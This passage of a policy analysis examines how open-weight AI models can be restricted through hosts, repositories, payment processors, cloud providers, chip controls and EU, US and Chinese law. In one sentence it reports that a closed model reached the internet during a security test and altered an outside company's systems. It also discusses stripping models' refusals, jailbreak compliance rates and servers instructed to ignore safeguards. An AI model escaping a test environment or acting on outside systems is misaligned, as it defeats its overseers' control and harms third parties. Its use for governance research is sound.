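These penalties don't work on an operator who has left the network. A host can stop work, collect its deposit and serve the forbidden model from its own web address. A group of hosts can also "fork" the network by copying its software, deleting the rule and starting a new network with deposits the old one can't seize. If a host earns $3,000 a month as a member and could earn $4,000 outside by serving the model, raising the deposit won't make staying worthwhile, because the host gets the deposit back when it leaves. A long withdrawal delay helps the network catch cheating that took place before the host left, but not anything the host does afterward.

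But a fork starts with no customers, no way to take card payments and no listing in a router's catalogue. Whether the host can earn $4,000 outside depends largely on the businesses that provide those things.

### Repositories

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies. GPT-5 sorted the search results, and nobody checked its work against human judgements. At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61% of those producers published only one. But three accounts made 52% of the copies, so 10a Labs considers the people who make copies the bottleneck in the supply.

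One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. It is unclear whether the company or the account's owner deleted them. 10a Labs states that copies of the models remain elsewhere but doesn't report a second search, so the number of models that survived is unknown. It is probably large, because several accounts often repackage the same model. For example, the model Venice.ai commissioned had 73 repackaged versions.

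For the same reason, deleting the three biggest accounts would remove half the copies but far fewer than half the models. Others could also replace the copies fairly quickly, since much of the work is automated. Deleting the third account, RichardErkhov, would remove over 25,000 other models along with its 364 uncensored ones. Deleting individual files is slower but much fairer.

Hugging Face has not enforced its rules consistently. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that the company did remove more political material, two models that imitated the Chinese president singing. Opponents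 of gates worry about this kind of selective removal.

### Civitai and the payment processors

The best-documented case of enforcement by intermediaries involves Civitai, a site where people share image models. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected details of more than 230,000 models on the site. Most were adapters, small files that change what a larger model draws, and about 15% of the adapters reproduced the likeness of a particular real person.

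Civitai changed its rules in stages. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that on 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site banned several kinds of sexual and self-harm content, stopped people from earning money on images of real people, and made those images harder to find. It still lost its processor and had to pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes to both payment pressure and new laws. Another site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted similar models because of the same payment pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

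Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Its users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models, and they wrote software to move the files to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, about one in ten. The true survival rate is higher, since people also kept private copies and may have used other sites.

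The surviving copies were harder to find because they had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity wouldn't show them. People who knew about a separate archive site could look up the old name there and follow a link to the copy. The ban probably did little to stop committed users but made casual visitors much less likely to come across the models.

Hugging Face could have made it even harder to keep the copies online. Civitai published a hash for each file, and the archive site used the same hashes, which suggests the copies were unaltered. If so, Hugging Face could have checked its files against a list of the deleted ones. People would then have had to change each file before uploading it again, which is easy but takes some effort. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still there more than a week after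 the report.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 image models across eight sites that their makers advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict, counting versions and copies separately. About 41% had mirrors on other sites. Many moved to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. CivArchive has no published content policy, but it mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so it depends on other companies to keep them.

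About 12% of the models in *Monet*, or about 2,900, were still accessible after a ban on their original site. This figure is a share of all the models found. A survival rate would be a share of the banned models, but nobody searching in 2026 could count those that had disappeared everywhere. If the sites had banned 4,000 models in total, the survival rate would be 72%, and if they had banned 20,000, it would be 14%.

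Pressure from payment processors works on businesses that sell to the public by card, but a volunteer who re-uploads a file has no card payments to lose. Chutes takes both cards and tokens, so without cards it would lose only the customers who don't want to handle cryptocurrency. Processors also aren't accountable to anyone in particular for these decisions. They had pushed Civitai to ban fetish content as well as material that harms real people.

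### Cloud providers and request routers

Cloud companies rent out many of the machines on which people run open-weight models. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari summarises, want the US government to require these companies to check who their customers are when they sell computing power for advanced AI development. The proposal is based on anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to know their customers. Heim and others have since suggested that cloud companies could also keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off customers who break the rules.

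The proposal suits training better than hosting. A company that trains a frontier model rents thousands of chips for months, so a cloud provider has few such customers to check and good reason to know them. A host can serve many open-weight models from one eight-GPU server, and its account looks like any other small business's. With an identity check, the provider would have the host's name but wouldn't learn which model was on the server. After a complaint, though, the provider would know whom to contact and could shut the machine down.

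Ansari also cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make such checks partly obsolete, because people can run the models outside the few big cloud providers. Checks by the biggest companies would mostly affect hosts who have nothing to hide or who need more hardware than they can own.

A request router controls which hosts a customer's software can reach, so if OpenRouter dropped a model, every host on its list would immediately lose OpenRouter's traffic for that model. Hosts could still take requests directly, and some routers are built to avoid this kind of control. AntSeed, which Delphi Digital profiles, lets providers announce themselves in a shared directory modelled on BitTorrent, with no company to approve listings. Customers would have to know about AntSeed and be willing to pay in digital dollars, so a refusal by the main routers would probably still reduce use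 considerably.

### Exposed Ollama servers

The survey of machines running Ollama by SentinelLABS and Censys gives an idea of how much hosting happens beyond the reach of these companies. Repeated internet scans produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 publicly reachable machines on 4,032 separately run networks.

The total overstates the number running at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the machines only once, while 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the observations. The survey also missed every private machine that doesn't respond to outside requests, so it can't measure self-hosting as a whole.

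The Hacker News (2026) reports 175,108 exposed Ollama servers, a little over 30% of them in China, with the US, Germany and France among the other leading countries. The largest cloud companies hosted 32% of the servers, another 32% were on home or telecom connections, and most of the rest were with smaller cloud firms or could not be classified. If the largest cloud companies all closed the exposed servers on their networks, about 119,000 would remain.

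A cloud company can disable a customer's server, but only the internet provider, if anyone, has similar power over a computer in someone's home. For 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, the researchers couldn't determine the type of network. An investigator who found one of these machines serving a dangerous model might not know whom to ask to stop it.

The survey provides little evidence about how often people misuse the machines. At least 201 had instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but the researchers could see such instructions only where the server revealed them. Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the three leading families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. These machines show that asking hosts to refuse cannot shut down small models, but they are much weaker evidence about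 a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

SentinelLABS notes that a handful of developers supply nearly all the models on these scattered machines. This makes the developer's decision to publish a model more important, because it is the last decision that a single organisation makes for everyone.

### Ethereum after the Tornado Cash sanctions

Ethereum, a large blockchain, offers a real-world test of what happens when most members of a permissionless network refuse to process something. In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that mixes people's deposits to hide who paid whom. Network members then had to decide whether to process its transactions.

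Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one member at random to propose the next block of transactions. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) explains that the proposer can leave out any transaction, but only for that turn. Many proposers get their blocks through "relays", services that pass on blocks assembled by specialists, and several relays promised to leave out sanctioned transactions.

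According to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023), relays that promised to comply with sanctions at first supplied more than 80% of relayed blocks. Every one of them still let some sanctioned transactions through, though far fewer than other relays did. *SoK* (2022) reports that none of the complying relays adapted promptly when the Treasury updated its sanctions list in November 2022.

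*SoK* found that sanctioned transactions still went through, with a median wait of 14.93 seconds, compared with 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones. The delay was short because a transaction needs to be included in only one block. If 80% of blocks exclude it, the average wait is five blocks, or one minute, and the chance that 20 blocks in a row (four minutes) exclude it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Even if 99% of blocks excluded it, the average wait would be 20 minutes. The measured wait was shorter than the 80% figure implies, presumably because some proposers didn't use relays and because of the leaks.

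So far this supports Delphi Digital. But *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum and two other blockchains, and found that use fell sharply after the sanctions. The pools for the largest sums emptied first. Activity had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the US lifted the sanctions. Most people stopped using the service even though nearly anyone could still have used it with a delay of a few seconds. The paper attributes this to legal and reputational pressure, which affected users directly and had little to do with how many blocks excluded their transactions.

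The fall doesn't show that criminals hid less money. Some users may have switched to other services, and those with a reputation to protect had more reason to leave than thieves did. A public decision against an AI model might similarly drive off companies and casual users first.

The comparison with AI hosting has other limits, which don't all support the same conclusion. A payment needs only one willing proposer, once, and including it costs that proposer almost nothing extra. Someone who uses a model for a week needs a host throughout, and the host has to keep the model loaded on expensive hardware. A small minority of willing hosts could therefore run out of capacity or raise its prices, while a minority of willing proposers does not. Ethereum also gives every willing proposer a turn, whereas a router can leave a host out.

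Nobody can use Tornado Cash without a blockchain, but a person can run a small model without any network. Sanctioned addresses are also easy to recognise because they are public and fixed, whereas an operator can disguise a model by modifying it, which changes its file.

### The hardware that the largest models need

Memory is a serious constraint for the largest models. A host has to hold all 744 billion of GLM-5.2's parameters in memory. The table shows the minimum for the weights alone, and the text of users' conversations needs additional memory.

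| How the weights are stored | Memory | GPUs with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 1,488 GB | 19 |
| 8 bits | 744 GB | 10 |
| 4 bits | 372 GB | 5 |

Compression to 4 bits cuts the hardware needed by about three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality. It is already the norm among people who run their own models. In the Ollama survey, 72% of all the formats the researchers saw used 4 bits, and 19% used 16.

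Operators can also divide a model among machines that are far apart. Petals did this in 2022 with a model of 176 billion parameters, but produced only about one token a second. The delay comes from the internet, because each token has to pass through every machine in turn before the next can start. Newer systems use a small model to predict several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the predictions in one pass. If a pass takes 200 milliseconds, one token per pass gives five tokens a second, while six correct predictions per pass give 30.

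Delphi Digital reports that a new project, c0mpute, ran a 4-bit GLM-5.2 this way at about 30 tokens a second on seven workstation GPUs in six US states. It also ran gpt-oss-120b at about 40 tokens a second on three RTX 4090 gaming cards. The project published detailed logs, but its software was only days old, and nobody had tested it with many users at once.

At 30 tokens a second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes under six minutes, compared with nearly three hours on the old Petals. That is tolerable for one person, but an attacker who needed 50 million tokens would have to wait 19 days or find several such groups of machines. A commercial host could do the same work much faster by running many requests in parallel, so refusals by commercial hosts still slow large operations.

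An attacker who split a model across strangers' machines would also expose the plan to every operator in the chain. Each machine has to decrypt the intermediate results to work on them, and Delphi Digital cites research that reconstructed prompts from such results with over 90% accuracy. The attacker could avoid this by running the model on their own GPUs, but would have to buy all seven.

Hardware limits weaken over time as small models improve. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Refusing to host the largest model of 2026 may keep its abilities from most people only until a much smaller model has them.

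### Gomes's case for governing hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on weights move risk without necessarily reducing it. If people can't get a model through auditable channels, they will turn to informal copies or to providers in countries with fewer rules. Countries without their own hardware will become more dependent on foreign clouds. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs, and China and the US have nearly as many of those regions as the rest of the world combined.

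This is a good argument against refusing a model without offering an alternative. Gomes accepts that a monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more users where auditors can see them. A network that refuses GLM-5.3 could likewise direct security researchers to a host that checks identities. This would still leave out some people with good reasons for needing the weights.

Gomes's evidence that restriction causes displacement is weaker. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. That shows employees ignoring their employers' rules, but it has little to do with open weights. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, but the smugglers were evading a hardware control, the kind he wants to rely on.

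His reason for preferring hardware is that chips are physical, hard to make and come from very few companies, while anyone can copy a file. He supports FlexHEG, a proposal to put a tamper-proof security processor in AI chips, and suggests three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on specific machines that have proved their identity, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
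3. Chips report to an oversight body at intervals. A chip that misses a report loses some of its abilities but doesn't shut down.

Gomes says these rules wouldn't restrict how people deploy models, so they wouldn't by themselves enforce a refusal to host. The rule on training records would also miss the most important modification here, removing a model's refusals, because it takes very little computing power, as Gomes points out when he criticises the EU's thresholds. The rule against unauthorised copies could work for a model that has never left its developer's machines. Copies of a published model already exist, and stopping people from using them would require chips that run only approved files.

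Such chips would give whoever controlled them enormous power. Gomes therefore wants to require several parties to sign each enforcement action, and proposes public logs, expiry dates for the rules and seats for civil society groups on the oversight body. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they require cooperation between governments that currently compete over AI.

Older chips are the bigger practical obstacle. Gomes replies that controls needn't cover everything at first, since new chips will gradually outnumber old ones. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had controls, the share without them would fall to one-eighth after three years. That might be enough to control the training of frontier models, which takes thousands of the best chips. But serving a model takes far fewer, and the old chips would still exist. An operator would need only seven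 of them to run GLM-5.2.

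## Legal duties of developers, modifiers and hosts

Laws that require safety testing of AI models mostly place the duty on the company that trained the model. People who alter a model afterwards usually do too little training to count as its developer, and hosts do no training. Hosts' legal duties mostly concern content, customers and defective products, and differ a good deal between the EU, the US and China.

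### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The rules apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market.

Providers have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source release is exempt from the first two. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that a licence doesn't qualify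 if it restricts use to research or sets extra conditions for large-scale users. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires the biggest hosts to pass a security review, and this safety condition may disqualify the model from the exemption.

Models with "systemic risk" don't get the exemption. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify that the testing must include malicious fine-tuning. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 comes closer, because it calls for testing that matches the methods realistic attackers would use.

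By a rough calculation, gpt-oss-120b is below the EU's training-compute threshold. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 2.1 million hours of training comes to at most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's worst-case tests were therefore probably more than EU law required. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs behind Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

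The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. A recall order can require the developer of an open-weight model to take down its own files, but it doesn't remove copies held by others.

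### Modifiers and hosts under the AI Act

The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Eight H100s at full speed do about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a day, so they would need roughly 26 years to reach it.

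Someone who removes a model's refusals on one rented server therefore falls far below the threshold. The rule spares thousands of hobbyists and small firms from paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk, and the most worrying modifications are among those that need the least of it.

A host that serves someone else's weights isn't normally the model's provider either. If it offers the model through its own chat page, it is probably the provider of an "AI system", a separate category. It must then tell people they are dealing with a machine and avoid the practices the Act bans. Stricter duties apply to uses such as hiring. None of these duties requires an ordinary chat host to check whether the model can help someone write an exploit.

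The guidelines make an exception when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release. In that case, they treat a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market as the model's provider, so the testing duties can pass to a business that had no part in the training.

### Compensation for defective software

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people harmed by a product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but it doesn't require testing in advance. It counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Companies can't claim, so a business that loses its customer database to a hacker would have to rely on another law.

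The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges for the software or takes personal data in return, unless the data is used only for purposes such as improving the software's security. A hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model for free is exempt, but a host that builds the same model into a paid service can be liable, even for defects the hobbyist introduced. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives its weights away to attract customers for its other services.

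Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also becomes a manufacturer. It sets no computing threshold for modifications, so it can apply to a business that sells a model with the refusals removed, which the AI Act's one-third rule would not cover.

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it doesn't. Under the Directive, whether a product is defective depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the public includes people who never chose to use the product. This weakens the defence that a model without refusals worked as advertised. A deliberate attack by a customer makes causation harder to argue, but doesn't automatically clear the manufacturer.

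### The voluntary US review

In the US, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. A classified benchmark measures the model's hacking ability. The order rejects mandatory licensing, so it is formally voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the threat of immediate export controls backs it in practice.

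On 4 August officials showed AI companies the framework for these reviews, but the White House doesn't plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. During a review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.

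The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials at the same meeting said an extension to open-weight models was under consideration. A week later, on 12 August, WIRED reported that the administration planned one. Even then, the review would be an arrangement between the government and developers. Hosts would have no duties under it and would not receive the classified benchmark results to use in their own decisions.

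### The case for and against the exclusion

The main argument for exempting open models from government testing is that the results would soon be out of date. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), Oktenli argues that people will fine-tune, compress and add tools to a published model, and that users may still trust the modified copies because the government looked at the original. He would rather test high-risk deployments with their actual tools and permissions, and have developers publish model hashes and repeatable evaluations. He also expects a mandatory review to favour big companies that can afford months of legal work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would cede leadership in them to other countries.

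The point about copies is a good objection to testing only the published version, but a much weaker one to a worst-case evaluation, which covers many later modifications in advance. The cost to small developers may be lower than Oktenli fears, since Axios expects the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. His proposal to test deployments would help with a hospital or power company that cooperates, but an anonymous host is unlikely to volunteer.

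MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives an example that counts against excluding open-weight models from the review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, Muse Spark 1.2 would get less government scrutiny than Muse Spark 1.1, even though Meta can switch off the closed model but could never withdraw the published weights.

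MacCarthy responds to the point about removable safeguards by noting that people can also remove them from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on the closed model's answers. This response is only partly convincing, because a closed provider can still shut the accounts of customers it catches. But a review can also measure what the weights are capable of, and that information is more useful when the release is irreversible. The exclusion is therefore hard to justify for the most capable open models, even if there are good reasons to exempt smaller ones.

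A voluntary US review would still miss most of the leading open-weight models, because Chinese companies make them. MacCarthy wants to make compliance a condition of US market access for every model, foreign or domestic, and to ban those that fail. That is the kind of mandatory scheme the June order rejected.

### State laws

California's SB 53 (2025) imposes duties on developers of open models. It covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of their risk assessments. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which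 takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

Both laws apply to developers. California's law counts the computing power the developer itself used, so a person who fine-tunes a frontier model for a few days doesn't become a frontier developer. A host that only runs the model has no duty under either law to test it or to report what customers do with it.

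The threshold also leaves out the models that hosts are most likely to serve. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ operations as of 20 October 2026, and the largest estimates were about a fifth of that. These models can exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. A host in California could offer nearly all the best open-weight models without any of them coming from a developer covered by SB 53.

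### What export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those in the US. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

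The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule that lets it tell a company that specific exports need a licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreign use of software that stays on US servers, according to Lawfare. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote access from abroad.

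The order worked anyway because Anthropic held the only authorised copies. If it had published the weights, it could have shut down its own service but not those run by others. US export rules also generally don't apply to published information. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that a rule from January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

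Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since a licence can cover hardware that anonymous hosts need. Before publication, the government could also target the developer by ordering a US lab not to send unpublished weights abroad, which would in effect stop a public release. The lab might challenge that order as a restriction on speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled for a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

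MacCarthy argues that a US ban could also reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that the real gap is offshore hosts and customers. He is probably right about whom a ban could reach, but export law is poorly suited to banning companies from offering a model inside the US, because it governs what leaves the country and the models in question mostly come from China. The Commerce Department has a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar order could forbid US companies to host a named model. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, reported in August that officials were considering restrictions on US firms' access to Chinese open models but hadn't agreed on what to do.

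Just Security objects that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping such controls and focusing on the firms that provide access to models. It considers these firms often the best placed to act, and a host can at least close a customer's account.

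### An antitrust exemption in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes, instead of a ban, a condition on the antitrust protection that the leading US labs want from Congress. The protection would cover cooperation against security threats, including Chinese companies that train models on the labs' outputs. Labs that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

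The aim is to win users back from Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. The Manhattan Institute also argues that American models are safer, citing a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This difference matters to a business that runs a model without modifying it, but much less to an attacker, who can remove the refusals from either country's models.

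The proposal would make an independent evaluation a legal condition of some releases, which neither the June order nor SB 53 does. But a lab that must release a model by a certain date has a reason to want it to pass quickly, and so do the politicians who promised it. The Manhattan Institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' own business. As Chinese models improve, a competitive American release has to become more capable too, so there could eventually be no model that meets all three conditions. If a model fails the evaluation, the statute would need to let the lab miss that release without losing its protection.

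Participation would be voluntary, and only the lab would have duties. A host could use the evaluated model, or a modified copy of it, without any obligations under the arrangement.

### China's rules for services and its support for openness

China regulates hosts more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI (2023) apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through an API, whether or not they trained the model. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones.

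A model without refusals would fail that test, so a host serving it to the Chinese public would have a legal problem that it wouldn't have in California. But most of the risks TC260 lists concern political content, discrimination and people's rights, so a service could pass and still run a model with dangerous hacking capabilities.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) also warns that flaws in a base model can carry over to models built on it. More specific rules may follow. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them.

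The Chinese government strongly supports open release. In July 2026 President Xi urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Cheung and Wang give several reasons. China has far less computing power than the US, so it benefits when outside developers improve its models. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to published weights. Banks, ministries and the military can run an open model offline, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off.

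A senior engineer at Z.ai, which publishes large open-weight models, told Cheung and Wang that releasing them changes little for Chinese security because few people can run the largest models at a threatening scale. That claim is becoming less true, as one project has already run a compressed GLM-5.2 on seven workstation GPUs.

Chinese officials were also considering limits by then. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a meeting where the Commerce Ministry, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed curbs on overseas access, with options as strict as barring public release. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the law scholar Chen Bing had proposed three levels of control: registration for basic open technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no open release for technology related to national security.

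### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide, counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The second group includes the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

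- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on a recognised evaluation.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model met the first condition, and four met the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because the ranking can be based on general performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, is well below the size threshold but might qualify through its popularity.

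The draft covers hacking in separate entries. AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities would need a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure would be prohibited if it met the specified thresholds. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, so a successor might need a licence even if it were small. The draft would therefore regulate dangerous abilities more directly than California's law does, but it is weak for open weights because a developer could test only the version it plans to publish.

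The draft excludes technology in the public domain, so it would not affect models that are already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rules become final. The ministry proposes "automatic licensing" for restricted technology that a company wants to open-source. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects the priority to be monitoring releases rather than obstructing them, but warns that the ministry could later use the same process to delay or block them. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, about as long as Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights.

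CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models and considers the effect on AI sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on AI it controls. Japan and Singapore have supported national models built on Chinese weights. They could keep using those weights if China stopped publishing, but they might not get the next generation. Colville's reading seems to fit the draft's text better, because a government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to offer them automatic licences. The risk CNAS raises concerns how a later government might use the power.

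One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including when they license weights to someone abroad. It isn't clear whether they must also register when they post weights for anyone to download. The rest was still a proposal on 3 December, according to HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

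The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a Chinese company that deploys a covered model abroad would also be exporting it, though the company might get an automatic licence if it owned the servers. A foreign host that downloads public weights isn't exporting anything from China.

### An altered model on anonymous machines

Suppose in 2027 someone using a pseudonym downloads a Chinese open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. They remove its refusals, spend a week training it on eight rented H100s to write exploits, and post the modified copy for free. Anonymous operators in Germany, the US, China and Brazil run it on their machines. A company in Portugal with six employees runs the website, takes card payments under its own brand and forwards each request to one of those machines. A customer uses the model to attack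 a Spanish hospital, and a patient is injured when equipment fails.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Had to evaluate its own model for systemic risk | No federal testing duty, and below California's threshold | A similar new release might need a licence |
| Modifier | About 1,400 times too little training to become a provider | Not a frontier developer | Started from public weights, which the draft leaves out |
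| Anonymous operators | No clear testing duty | No testing duty | Possible service duties if they serve the Chinese public |
| Website company | Duties as provider of an AI system, and possible liability to the patient | No testing duty as a host | Service rules apply if it serves the Chinese public |

The Commission could ask the original developer for its evaluation. If the developer had tested the model properly, including after fine-tuning, it would have met its main duty even though the copy later caused harm. It might still have to report the incident and reconsider its next release.

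The AI Act's model rules do not cover the modifier, and the Product Liability Directive probably does not either, because the modifier charged nothing. Criminal law fits better. A 2013 EU directive makes it an offence to supply a program made mainly for hacking, if the supplier intends it to be used that way. A boast in the copy's description might be enough evidence of intent, but a neutral description that mentions security research would make prosecution much harder. In either case, the authorities would have to identify the modifier.

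The patient's most realistic claim is against the Portuguese company. It sold access under its own name, so it can be liable as a manufacturer even though it did no training and owned none of the machines. The patient would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury. Winning may not help the patient much, because a six-person company is unlikely to have the money to compensate for serious injuries, and the AI Act doesn't require it to insure against such claims. The hospital can't use the Directive to recover its own losses.

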